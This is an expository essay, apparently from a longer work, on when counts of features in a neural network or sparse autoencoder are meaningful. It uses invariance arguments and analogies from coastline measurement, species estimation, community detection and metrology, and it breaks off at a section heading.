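*Statistical models as natural transformations* (Vaccarino, 2026) compares this condition with a simpler one that the statistician Tjur proposed in response to McCullagh. Tjur calls a parameter meaningful if removing some of the sampled values leaves it unchanged. His example of a parameter that fails is the average expected outcome in a regression. Suppose a plot that receives x units of fertiliser has an expected yield of 2 + 0.5x. Plots with 0, 2 and 4 units have an average expected yield of 3. Adding a plot with 10 units raises the average to 4, although the effect of fertiliser is the same. The intercept and slope don't change, so they pass.

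For experiments that sort units into groups, Vaccarino proves that a quantity can meet Tjur's condition only if it does not depend on the sample size or on how many units each group contains. The number of latents ever active in a sample therefore fails the condition. A count of latents that are active on more than a given share of tokens can also fail. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a latent is active on 1.5% of the tokens in English text and never in French text. The latent is counted on an English collection but not on one that is half French, where its share is 0.75%, although the network processes the English texts the same way in both.

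When a quantity is not natural, a closely related one sometimes is. In an experiment with two equally large groups, the total variance is s + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4, where s is the variance within each group and μ₁ and μ₂ are the group means. With s = 4 and means of 10 and 16, the total is 13. Vaccarino shows that the variance within groups is the only natural correction of the total that leaves the value for a single merged group unchanged. For the latents, a researcher could similarly report separate counts for English and French.

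A quantity that fails this test can still be useful. A farmer who owns only those four plots may well want their average yield, and an operator who handles one fixed mix of texts may want a count for that mix. But anyone who applies the count to other texts needs a reason to think it holds for them too.

Vaccarino separates three changes a study can undergo: removing, relabelling and merging groups. Removing or relabelling groups preserves whether two groups are distinct, but merging them does not. Merging also fails to preserve a count of distinct things.

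### Changes that leave a network's computation intact

Reordering hidden units is the simplest change that has no effect on a network's output. In a layer with hidden values h = σ(W₁x + b) and output W₂h, where σ acts on each unit separately, reordering the rows of W₁ and the entries of b in the same way reorders the hidden units. Reordering the columns of W₂ to match restores the original output. Reordering alone gives a layer with 10 hidden units 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent versions.

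Some layers also let us rescale individual units. The ReLU, a common choice for σ, returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero otherwise, so ReLU(az) = a × ReLU(z) for any a > 0. We can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a and divide its outgoing weights by a without changing the layer's output. The factor must be positive because a negative one would turn inactive units on and active units off.

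In the residual stream we can rotate everything at once. Let R be a rotation and Rᵀ the reverse rotation, so RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Each layer normalises the stream x, reads the result through a matrix A, computes some function g, and adds to the stream through a matrix B:

new x = x + B g(A n(x)),

where n is the normalisation. Now rotate the token's starting values, and replace every A by ARᵀ and every B by RB. If n(Rx) = R n(x), the function g receives

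ARᵀ n(Rx) = ARᵀR n(x) = A n(x),

which is the same input as before. The layer then adds RB g(A n(x)) to Rx, and the sum is R times the old result. The stream therefore stays a rotated copy of the original through every layer. The final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, needs the same adjustment as A, and the output is then unchanged.

Whether n(Rx) = R n(x) holds depends on the kind of normalisation. RMSNorm, which many current models use, divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, which rotation doesn't change. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Unequal gains would break the equation, but we can first absorb them into A. LayerNorm, an older design, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so R must preserve the line through (1, 1, …, 1) unless we first build the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream.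 Some models apply gains to a layer's output just before adding it to the stream. No matrix comes between these gains and the stream to absorb them, so unequal gains rule out most rotations.

Models with RMSNorm also allow the whole stream to be rescaled. If the starting values and every B are multiplied by the same factor, the normalisation divides that factor out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

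Without normalisation, R could be any invertible matrix, with its inverse in place of Rᵀ. This is the case inside an attention head, which uses one matrix to compute a "value vector" for each token and another to map a weighted sum of these vectors back to the stream. Any invertible matrix can go between the two if its inverse follows it. For example, the matrix that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) turns the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.71. A rule that merges similar value vectors could therefore give different counts for the same head. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, the available changes preserve angles, so they don't affect cosine similarity.

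### How particular counts behave

A 45-degree rotation of the stream can turn the activation (1, 1) into (√2, 0). The number of nonzero coordinates falls from two to one, but the network still computes the same function. The rank of a set of activations, the number of independent directions they span, stays the same. For example, the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank two in any rotated version of the network.

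Whether rescaling changes a count of hidden units depends on the threshold. Suppose a ReLU unit has the value 0.4. Doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights raises the value to 0.8. A count of units above zero includes this unit in both versions, but a count of units above 0.5 includes it only after the rescaling.

| Count | Reorder hidden units | Rescale ReLU units | Rotate the stream |
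|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ReLU units above 0 | Same | Same | Same |
| Hidden ReLU units above 0.5 | Same | Can change | Same |
| Nonzero coordinates of a stream activation | Same | Same | Can change |
| Rank of a set of stream activations | Same | Same | Same |

A researcher who needs a threshold above zero can apply it to each unit's value multiplied by the length of its outgoing weight vector. If that length is 3, the unit at 0.4 contributes 1.2 to the stream. After the rescaling, its value is 0.8, the length is 1.5, and the contribution is still 1.2.

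Even the number of units above zero can depend on how the model is described, if the units are gated. Many recent language models have gated units, which multiply a gate by an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs. Flipping the signs of the weights in that sum and of the unit's outgoing weights makes a positive unit negative without changing the model's output. This can change the number of units above zero, but not the number that are nonzero.

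Noise usually gives real activations full rank, so researchers count only the directions with substantial variance. If the threshold is a fixed number, this count depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose the variances along three perpendicular directions are 9, 0.9 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the count is two. Doubling every activation multiplies the variances by four, and the count becomes three. A relative rule, such as "the fewest directions that hold 99% of the variance", gives two in both cases.

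Similarly, rotating a sparse autoencoder's activations, encoder weights and dictionary together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the coefficients. The best dictionary for the rotated activations is therefore the rotated dictionary, and the number of active latents stays the same. This differs from the earlier example of two dictionaries for the activation (1, 1), where the dictionary changed but the activation did not.

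It need not survive a change in the size of the stream. Take an activation of size a along a single dictionary direction of length one. The standard training objective favours the coefficient s that minimises

(a − s)² + λs,

which is s = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, an activation of 0.4 gets a coefficient of zero, while one of 0.8 gets 0.3. Doubling the stream with λ fixed can therefore make an inactive latent active. Researchers can prevent this by dividing the activations by their average length before training.

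These tests need some justification, because two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, for example, and their step counts should differ. But a rotated network goes through the same steps as the original, and every activation in one corresponds to exactly one in the other.

Other changes are harder to classify. We can replace a hidden unit with two copies of itself and halve the outgoing weights of each. The model's output stays the same, but the number of active units rises by one whenever the original unit would have been active. That rise is correct if the estimand is the number of active units, but wrong if it is the number of distinct signals the layer computes. The weights don't determine which of these to count, so the researcher has to decide when defining the estimand.

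### When training favours a basis

Even if the architecture permits every rotation of the stream, training may not make every rotation equally likely. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, sets its step size separately for each weight, so the trained network can depend on the axes. For example, a few coordinates of the stream might end up with unusually large values. A rotated copy of the network would have the same outputs, but training would hardly ever produce it. A count of large coordinates would then describe the trained network, even though the count depends on the basis.

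Counting large coordinates along the residual stream's own axes, rather than any others, requires experimental evidence that those axes are special. One possible test compares them with random rotations. If an activation of 1,000 numbers is scaled so that the average of their squares is one, then after a random rotation each coordinate follows roughly a standard normal distribution, and about 2.7 of the 1,000 lie outside the range from −3 to 3. If the stream's own axes regularly give 40, they are special in some way, though this would not show that the large coordinates stand for concepts. If they give two or three, the test provides no reason to prefer those axes.

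Hidden layers are different because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would generally change the result. The architecture therefore gives the axes a special role there, but it does not fix the order or scale of the units.

A researcher can also choose the axes by a property that rotates with the network, such as "the perpendicular axes that give the fewest nonzero coordinates on average". Suppose the activations are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The stream's own axes give two nonzero coordinates for each activation, and the diagonals give one. Rotating the network rotates the best axes with it, so the minimum remains one. The minimum is also the same whichever set of axes is used when several tie for the best result. This count is invariant, but it still depends on the rule "as few as possible", which the researcher has to state.

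### Why invariance is not enough

A method that returns 7 for every network passes all these tests. A count must also change when the property it is supposed to measure changes. Suppes and Zinnes cover this requirement in their account of what it takes for numbers to represent anything, before they discuss meaningfulness. Numbers represent weight only if a heavier object always gets a larger number than a lighter one, so giving every object a 7 fails if any two objects differ in weight.

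Rank can fail in the same way, depending on what it is used to estimate. Suppose a model stores three features in a two-dimensional space, as arrows 120 degrees apart. The activations have rank two, and the rank stays at two if further training adds a fourth feature in the same plane. Rank correctly measures how many dimensions the activations occupy, but it can't exceed the number of dimensions in the space, so it can't count features in superposition.

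To check for this kind of failure, a researcher needs networks known to differ in the property, such as a small network built to contain three features and another built to contain four. This comparison is rarely possible with large language models, because nobody knows the correct count in advance.

### Instruments that are themselves learned

An autoencoder is a measuring instrument that researchers train instead of designing by hand, so a count may also depend on how the training went. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes that such instruments should meet a requirement called measurement stability, which means that all admissible versions of the instrument agree on the same observations, up to the permissible changes of scale. A version is admissible if it is another legitimate way to measure the same quantity, such as the same design retrained on new data.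 An instrument for surface temperature is not an admissible version of one for air temperature.

Two versions of a count with a fixed unit must give the same number, whereas two temperature readings can agree even if one is in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. If a researcher claims only that the ratio between two models' counts is stable, only that ratio must match across versions.

Low error doesn't guarantee stability. One thermometer might read 1 degree too high on hot days and 1 degree too low on cold days, while another does the reverse. Both have a mean squared error of 1, yet they always differ by 2 degrees, and which one reads higher depends on the weather.

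Žliobaitė found a disagreement of this kind in real data. She trained two linear models to infer air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical and humidity sensors. She trained both on an early period and tested them on a later one after a gap. The models would have been interchangeable on the usual tests. Their errors were comparable in both periods, their stated uncertainty matched their actual errors about equally well, and added input noise affected them similarly. But the difference between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature.

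Žliobaitė concludes that neither output qualifies as a measurement of temperature, because the value depends on which model produced it. That seems too strong for this example, because temperature is well defined and the data include the true readings, so one could calculate each model's error at each temperature and correct for it. The evidence is also limited to two simple models, with sensors chosen for the demonstration. Her conclusion is more worrying for interpretability, where nobody has the equivalent of a reference thermometer. If two autoencoders reconstruct the activations equally well but imply 12 and 20 concepts, there is no list of the model's true concepts to show which number is wrong.

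Žliobaitė recommends deliberately training several versions of an instrument, treating their disagreement as information rather than noise, and accepting a modest loss of accuracy for more stability. Stability cannot be the only criterion, since a method that always returns 7 is perfectly stable. She accepts that a stable instrument may be inaccurate, but checking accuracy is harder for a count of concepts than for temperature, because the count can be wrong even when reconstruction error is low.

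## Counts that depend on the method in statistics, ecology and metrology

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check a count against. Researchers in older fields have had the same problem when measuring coastlines or counting species and social groups, but they have found claims they can defend. These claims differ by field because the numbers depend on the method for different reasons.

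### The length of a coastline

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson compared measurements of frontiers and coasts while working on a quantitative theory of the causes of war. According to SFI Press' *Fractals, Self-Similarity, and Power Laws*, Richardson's 1961 paper inspired a better-known one by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot.

Mandelbrot (1967), in *How long is the coast of Britain*, describes walking a pair of dividers along a map. The dividers stay open at a fixed distance G, and the length of the coast is the number of steps times G. A smaller G follows bays that a larger one steps across, so the length rises. Richardson had found that it rises according to a simple formula,

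L(G) = F × G^(1 − D),

where F and D are constants for the coast in question. For the west coast of Britain D is 1.25, so halving G multiplies the length by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, and four halvings double it. The number of steps, which is a count, grows by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.38, at each halving.

Even the ranking of two coasts can depend on G. In the invented example below, coast A has a D of 1.25, the same as Britain's, and coast B has a D of 1.02, the same as South Africa's unusually smooth coast.

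| Divider opening | Coast A | Coast B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 2,000 km | 2,200 km |
| 50 km | 2,378 km | 2,231 km |
| 25 km | 2,828 km | 2,262 km |

On a circle, the measured length approaches a limit as G shrinks, so a geographer could call the large-G values approximations to the true length. Mandelbrot constructs curves that have no such limit. One construction replaces a line of length 1 with a kinked line of eight segments, each a quarter as long, and then keeps replacing every segment in the same way. The total length is 2 after one step, 4 after two and 8 after three. The resulting curve is made of eight quarter-size copies of itself, so D = log 8 / log 4 = 1.5.

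A geographer can therefore claim that coast A measures 2,378 km with a 50 km opening, and that its D is 1.25 over the range of openings tested. D does not depend on which opening in that range the geographer chooses. It can still depend on how dimension is defined, since Mandelbrot warns that different definitions often give different results. He also admits that Richardson's data are merely compatible with the idea that coasts are random self-similar curves.

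Dictionary length resembles the divider opening in that a researcher can vary it and report how a count changes, which is more informative than the count at one arbitrary length. But the change may not follow a formula as simple as Richardson's. A longer dictionary may also rearrange the directions of a shorter one, whereas a smaller divider opening only adds detail to the same coast. The count would also grow somewhat on any network, because a longer dictionary has room for more latents, so the growth rate describes the model only if it differs from the rate on a null model.

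### Peaks in a distribution

A probability density is a curve that shows how probable different values are in a population, and its peaks are called modes. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, shows that data can support a lower bound on the number of modes, such as "at least three", but generally not an upper bound without further assumptions about the density.

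For example, adding 50 extremely narrow spikes, each holding one hundred-millionth of the probability, to a density with one peak gives it 51 modes. A sample of 10,000 observations has only about a 0.5% chance of including even one from a spike, so it cannot rule the spikes out. A density with too few modes is easier to rule out. If the data show three large groups with clear gaps between them, a density with two modes would have to put a substantial share of its probability in the wrong place.

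Donoho uses this asymmetry to set a lower limit on the number of modes. The statistician considers all the distributions compatible with the data at, say, 95% confidence, and finds the smallest number of modes that any of them has. The true number is at least that large, with at least 95% confidence. An upper limit requires an assumption that excludes the spikes, such as a minimum width for a peak.

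Devroye and Lugosi (2002) reach a more positive result under a different criterion. They show that a suitable rule for telling densities with one mode from all others makes only finitely many mistakes as observations accumulate. However, someone with 10,000 observations can't tell from this guarantee whether the rule has already made its last mistake.

A researcher could adapt Donoho's procedure to dictionaries by reporting the smallest number of entries in any dictionary that reconstructs the activations to within a stated error. In the recipe example, French recipes alone give a lower bound of one, and adding other French text raises it to two. One trained autoencoder does not give such a bound, because it may have split a single feature among several latents.

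Donoho's statistician can only observe samples from the population, whereas an interpretability researcher can also intervene on the model. The researcher's disadvantage is that "concept", unlike "mode", has no exact definition.

### Components of a mixture

Statisticians often treat data as a mixture, in which each observation comes from one of several sources, called components. The components might be bell curves with different centres. A cluster is the set of observations that came from one component.

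Many researchers have used a Dirichlet process mixture to avoid fixing the number of components in advance. This Bayesian model has infinitely many components, but any finite dataset uses only some of them. Under one common prior, the nth observation has a 1/n chance of starting a new cluster, so the expected number of clusters before considering the data values is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 observations and 9.8 for 10,000. Fitting the model to the data updates this expectation, and researchers have treated the updated number of clusters as an estimate of the number of components.

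Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, tested that reading on the simplest possible case, where all the data come from one bell curve and the correct number of clusters is one. They proved first that the probability the model gives to one cluster cannot settle above about 0.74, however large the sample, and then that it falls to zero as the sample grows. This happens because, with n observations, a grouping that puts one particular observation in its own cluster is roughly 1/n times as probable as the grouping with a single cluster. There are n such groupings, so their combined probability does not shrink as n grows.

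The same model estimates the density correctly, because surplus components can have almost no weight. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that the failure extends to a wide range of component shapes and to a larger family of models. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the result further. In simulations, *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) used 50 datasets of 10,000 observations each, drawn from four components, and the Dirichlet process mixture tended to give more than four.

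Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior on the number of components, which means stating in advance how probable each number is. Under general conditions, the estimate then converges on the true number. Ignoring tiny clusters also helps in practice, but Miller and Harrison object that doing so abandons the model, and that it is unclear what other model would justify it. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* discusses other remedies, such as a prior on the parameter that controls how readily new clusters form. It also describes the model with a prior on the number of components as harder to compute, which Miller and Harrison call a common misperception.

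The guarantee requires the components to have the shape the statistician assumed. If one source produces a lopsided curve and the model contains only symmetrical bell curves, it takes several of them to fit the curve closely, and the number grows as the fit improves. The count is then the number of bell curves needed to approximate that one source.

Researchers can make the same mistake with sparse autoencoders, because an autoencoder can have low reconstruction error and still give the wrong count, just as a density estimate can be good when the count is wrong. The remedy is harder to apply here, because researchers would first have to show that a language model's activations come from a definite list of concepts, combined in the way the autoencoder assumes.

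### Species that nobody has seen

An ecologist who traps beetles in a forest will usually miss some species. Suppose the traps contain S = 100 species, of which f₁ = 20 are singletons, represented by one beetle each, and f₂ = 10 are doubletons, represented by two. As *Richness Estimation and Completeness* explains, many singletons suggest that many species remain unseen. The statistician Anne Chao's widely used estimate of the total is

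S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 100 + 400/20 = 120.

Béguinot (2014), in *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species*, notes that the original derivation gives a lower bound on the number of missing species. The argument is short. Suppose that species i turns up λᵢ times on average, and that its catches follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events. The expected number of unseen species is then the sum of e^(−λᵢ) over all species. The expected f₁ is the sum of λᵢe^(−λᵢ), and the expected f₂ is the sum of λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. By a standard result about sums, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

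(expected f₁)² ≤ (expected unseen) × 2 × (expected f₂).

Dividing by twice the expected f₂ gives the bound. The two sides are equal only if every species is equally easy to catch.

When species differ greatly in how often they turn up, the true total can be far above the estimate. In a forest with 50 species that each turn up twice on average and 1,000 that each turn up 0.01 times, an ecologist can expect to see about 53 species, with f₁ near 23.4 and f₂ near 13.6. Chao's formula adds about 20, for a total of 73. "At least 73" is true, but the forest holds 1,050 species. Because the estimate comes from a sample, it can also exceed the true total by chance, and ecologists attach a confidence interval to it.

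*A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* attributes the popularity of such estimators to their robustness, since they don't assume anything about how detection probabilities vary between species. An ecologist who assumes a distribution for those probabilities can estimate the total itself, but the estimate then depends on the distribution assumed for species that nobody has caught.

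More trapping reduces this uncertainty. It doesn't settle disputes about what a species is. Zoologists long counted giraffes as one species, and some now count four, without anyone having discovered a new animal. Suppose a second taxonomist examines the same beetles and decides that in five of the ten doubletons, the two beetles belong to different species. Then S is 105, f₁ is 30 and f₂ is 5, and the estimate becomes

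105 + 900/10 = 195.

Five classification decisions raised the estimate from 120 to 195, because each one added a species to the observed count and replaced a species recorded twice with two recorded once each.

A researcher who records which latents become active in a sample of texts may also miss some, and could estimate how many by applying Chao's formula to the latents that were active in exactly one or two texts. The researcher has some advantages over the ecologist, since the size of the dictionary sets a known maximum and more text is easy to get. But the formula can only estimate how many entries of this dictionary would eventually become active. More text won't settle whether two latents stand for the same concept, which is similar to the taxonomists' dispute. Taxonomists can at least appeal to breeding and ancestry, whereas the units in a dictionary depend partly on the training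 objective.

### Communities in a network

In network science, a community is a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest, such as a circle of friends. *20 years of network community detection* (2022) describes community detection as "not very well posed" because researchers don't agree on what a community is. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) also notes the variety of definitions but presents it as a strength, since networks that arise in different ways can have different kinds of structure.

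One popular definition relies on a score called modularity. For a division of a network with L links into groups, the score is

Q = sum over groups s of [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ],

where l_s is the number of links inside group s and d_s is the total number of link ends attached to its nodes. The squared term is the share of links one would expect inside the group if the links were placed at random. The best division is the one with the highest Q.

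In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 cliques, each made of five nodes that are all linked to one another, with a single link between neighbouring cliques. Most people would count 30 communities. But modularity is 0.876 when each clique is its own community and 0.888 when neighbouring cliques are merged in pairs, so 15 communities score higher than 30.

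For a ring of 20 cliques, their formula gives a score of 0.859 for the separate cliques and 0.855 for the pairs, so the count is 20. Adding ten cliques to this ring therefore reduces the number of communities from 20 to 15, although the original cliques are unchanged. This happens because the formula includes L, which makes the standard for each group depend on the size of the whole network.

Other methods fit a stochastic block model, in which the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on the groups they belong to. *Community detection in networks* (2016) explains how to choose the number of groups by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the network. The sender transmits the groups, then a table of how many links run between each pair of groups, and then the links themselves. With more groups, the links take fewer bits but the table takes more, and the best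 number of groups minimises the total.

That number depends on how the sender encodes the table. In a book on the growth of networks, Vazquez (2026) compares two codes for the same kind of division. A flat code lists every entry separately, which takes about ½B² log₂ m bits for B groups and m links. With 1,000 links, ten groups need roughly 500 bits and 20 groups need 2,000. This limits a flat code to about √n communities in a network of n nodes. A nested code treats the table as a smaller network with its own groups, then does the same with each new table, which raises the limit to about n/log n. For 100,000 nodes, the limits are about 316 and 8,700.

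Vazquez fitted both codes to between 80 and 90 real networks and measured how fast the number of communities grows with n. It grew as n^0.63 under the flat code and as n^0.80 under the nested code. He then found that even the second exponent was misleading, because it came from comparing different kinds of network. In a co-authorship network that he tracked over time, the exponent was about 1.01. With these three exponents, a hundredfold increase in size would multiply the number of communities by about 18, 40 or 105. The evidence for the last figure is limited, since only three of the systems he studied had a usable record of their history, and one of those recorded the discovery of protein interactions rather than their growth.

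Some of the structure found with the nested code also comes from the code. When Vazquez built an artificial network with 64 equal groups and no larger structure, the fit recovered all 64 but arranged them in a tree with four branches at each level. He also tried a code that can encode a triangle or a square of links as a single unit. With that code, the shortest description he found of one artificial lattice needed only one group, although the nested code had found communities in it. He concludes that a density of communities is a property of the network and the code together, and that a figure given without the code is not a measurement.

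The data can favour one code over another. The nested code gave the shorter description for 13 of 14 real networks, and its descriptions were 1,772 bits shorter on average across all 14. Some conclusions also depend less on the code than the count does. For three of Vazquez's artificial growth rules, the flat and nested codes first favoured dividing the network at almost the same size, for example 70 nodes under one and 80 under the other.

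Peixoto (2021) distinguishes descriptive methods, which divide a network in a way that someone finds useful, from inferential methods, which try to recover how the network arose. In one of his examples, a descriptive method finds 13 communities in a purely random network, while an inferential method finds only one. He suggests that a study needs an inferential method if its conclusions would lose their value should the network turn out to be random. A sociologist who claims to have found 13 social circles therefore needs one, but a delivery company that wants to divide a road network into convenient districts does not.

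Peixoto's question also applies to a count of latents, and comparison with a random network answers it directly. Description length could also put dictionaries of different sizes on a common scale, since it includes the dictionary as well as the errors. But the shortest description, like the sparsest one in the recipe example, need not match the units that a model uses. A researcher can test this by altering one part of an activation and seeing whether the model still writes in French, while a sociologist with a list of friendships usually has no further evidence to check.

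### Quantities defined by a standard method

In metrology, the study of measurement, a "measurand" is the quantity that someone intends to measure. Some measurands are defined only by a procedure, and industry and public health rely on them every day.

A metal's Rockwell hardness depends on the method used to measure it. On the C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, adds a larger force for a set time, removes the larger force and records how much deeper the cone now sits. If the depth has increased by h millimetres, the hardness is 100 − h/0.002, so 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. The B scale uses a ball and a smaller total force. Engineers have conversion tables for particular metals, but no formula converts one scale to the other for all metals, because the two tests deform the material in different ways.

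The measured amount of dietary fibre in a food also depends on the method. Fibre is a mixture of carbohydrates that people cannot digest in the small intestine. Laboratories long measured it by treating food with enzymes, adding alcohol and weighing what remained solid, with corrections for protein and minerals. This method misses some short-chain carbohydrates because they dissolve in the alcohol, while newer methods include them. A food with 3 grams of fibre that stays solid and 2 grams that dissolves could have 3 grams on one label and 5 on another, even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

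Hardness numbers are useful because standards bodies specify the procedure in detail and laboratories check their results against shared reference samples. A buyer can then reject steel with a hardness below 60 without a theory of what hardness is. People learn from experience how hard a gear needs to be to resist wear.

Counts relative to a procedure could work in the same way. A company could publish a dictionary for one model, fix a threshold, and let auditors compare how many latents different prompts activate. Comparing models is harder because a dictionary trained on one model's activations does not generally fit another's, whereas the same diamond cone can test any suitable piece of steel. The company could standardise the training recipe instead, but dictionaries trained with different random seeds would still differ. The count would also need to have been shown to predict something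 users care about, as hardness predicts wear.

### Independent routes to one number

Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. Nobody could count the molecules directly, and at the start of the twentieth century some scientists still doubted that molecules existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin set out to determine the number in as many ways as possible.

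In one experiment, he suspended tiny grains of resin in water and counted how many floated at each height. Gravity pulls the grains down while collisions with water molecules keep them moving, so their number falls off with height as e^(−Nwh/RT), where N is Avogadro's number, w is the weight of a grain minus its buoyancy, h is the height, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. In another, he tracked how far single grains moved. The average squared distance along one axis after time t should be RTt/(3πηaN), where η is the viscosity of the water and a is the radius of a grain.

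Agreement between these experiments is informative because the same mistake would affect them differently. If Perrin had overestimated the radius by 10%, he would have overestimated the weight by 33%, since weight depends on the cube of the radius. The first experiment would then give 75% of the true N and the second 91%. Other estimates came from the blue of the sky, radioactive decay and other phenomena that don't involve resin grains. Perrin's *Les Atomes* (1913) lists about a dozen determinations, ranging from roughly 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³.

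A spread of 25% would be poor for a measurement of length, but if the methods had not been measuring a common quantity, their results could have differed by many powers of ten. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has objected that Perrin's calculations assumed the molecular theory from the start. On his view, the agreement showed that experiments could fix the theory's quantities consistently, but did not prove that molecules exist. Even this weaker conclusion can't be drawn from a count that depends on the procedure, because it requires several methods to agree on one quantity.

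For a count of concepts, the methods would need to be independent in the same way. Two autoencoders trained for sparse reconstruction share their most important assumption, so their agreement could come from the sparsity penalty. A better second method would avoid dictionaries, for instance by counting how many aspects of an activation a researcher can alter separately, each with a distinct effect on the model's behaviour. Both studies would also have to use the same definition of a concept, or agreement between their counts would be a coincidence.

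### From one thermometer to temperature

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Percy Bridgman argued that a concept gets its meaning from the operations that measure it, a view now called operationalism. Einstein had shown that physicists talked about simultaneous events without asking how anyone would establish that distant events were simultaneous, and Bridgman wanted to prevent similar surprises. He argued that measuring a field with a rod and measuring the distance to a star with light are different operations, so strictly speaking they define different concepts of length, and physicists should not assume that the two agree where nobody has compared them.

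Hardness and dietary fibre fit this account well. Critics object that elsewhere it creates too many concepts. A mercury thermometer and an electrical one would measure two different kinds of temperature, and any change to the design of either would create another. Nobody could say that a new thermometer is more accurate than an old one, because the two would measure different things. In interpretability, a strict operationalist would have to accept a new concept of "active feature" for every random seed, and could then never call the difference between two seeds an error.

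The history of thermometers, as the philosopher Hasok Chang tells it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows a middle position between operationalism and assuming that every instrument measures the same thing. Early thermometers gave very different readings. Suppose makers fill thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, mark each liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the space between evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, the makers would already need to know the temperature.

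In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings when he varied details that should not matter. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different starting pressures agreed closely, so Regnault preferred them. His test could rule out a type of thermometer without showing that the remaining types were correct.

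William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. Physicists could then calculate how far a real gas departs from the ideal and correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to develop better theory and instruments, and then use those to correct the standard. Bridgman's warning still applies at each stage, because extending the standard to new conditions requires its own evidence.

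Regnault's test resembles the measurement stability that Žliobaitė asks of learned instruments, and researchers can already apply it to autoencoders. Thomson's step is harder to copy because it would require a theory of how a network's behaviour differs when it represents two concepts instead of one. The theory would have to be precise enough for researchers to correct a dictionary's count with evidence not used to train the dictionary.

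## Counting the features in a learned dictionary

A statement such as "this layer has 60,000 features" is usually based on a sparse autoencoder. Five steps produce the number, and the researcher determines much of it before the model's activations have any influence.

| Step | What the researcher chooses | What the choice fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Set the dictionary size | The number of entries, m | The highest possible count |
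| Train the autoencoder | The penalty λ, or the number k of latents to keep | With k, how many latents can be active at a token; with λ, only how much activity costs |
| Drop dead latents | A minimum rate of activity and a sample of text | No number, though the result is usually close to m |
| Label the rest | A way of describing latents, a test and a pass mark | What qualifies as a feature |
| Merge duplicates | A similarity measure and a cut-off | How different two features have to be |

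Dropping the dead latents hardly changes the count, even though a network with few features might be expected to leave many entries idle. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They called a latent dead if it was active on fewer than one token in a million. About 0.1% were dead, leaving roughly 73,650. In a comparison autoencoder, whose dictionary was a set of random directions kept fixed during training, 0.5% were dead, leaving about 73,360.

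Many training methods also include an extra term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed, which brings them back into use. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used such a term with dictionaries of 65,536 latents. At every check, at most 16 latents (fewer than 0.025%) had been inactive throughout the previous ten million tokens. A count of live latents in these dictionaries is therefore nearly equal to the dictionary size the researchers chose.

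### Whether a dictionary has a right size

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) want a dictionary to consist of "atomic interpretable units", basic parts to which an explanation can assign credit for a model's output. Ideally, every concept has exactly one latent and every latent stands for exactly one concept, so the right dictionary size is the number of concepts in the layer, n. A dictionary with fewer than n latents either misses some concepts or has latents that stand for several. If it has more than n, some latents stay dead or duplicate others.

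Enlarging the dictionary until dead or duplicate entries appear is not a reliable way to find n, because the term that revives dead latents would hide the dead ones, and a surplus entry can also go to a combination of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. If the dictionary has nine entries, it can instead have one for each combination, and a blue square then activates only one. The sparsity term favours the nine-entry dictionary for the same reason that it favoured the "French recipe" direction in the two-dimensional example. That dictionary has no dead or duplicate entries, even though the network has only six features.

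Entries also multiply through feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe an example from earlier work at Anthropic, where a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as plain text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Whether the layer holds one base64 concept or three depends on how finely one divides concepts. Zhang and Wang accept this, and their criterion that a latent should stand for a single concept assumes a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, so n is undefined until someone states that level.

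### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

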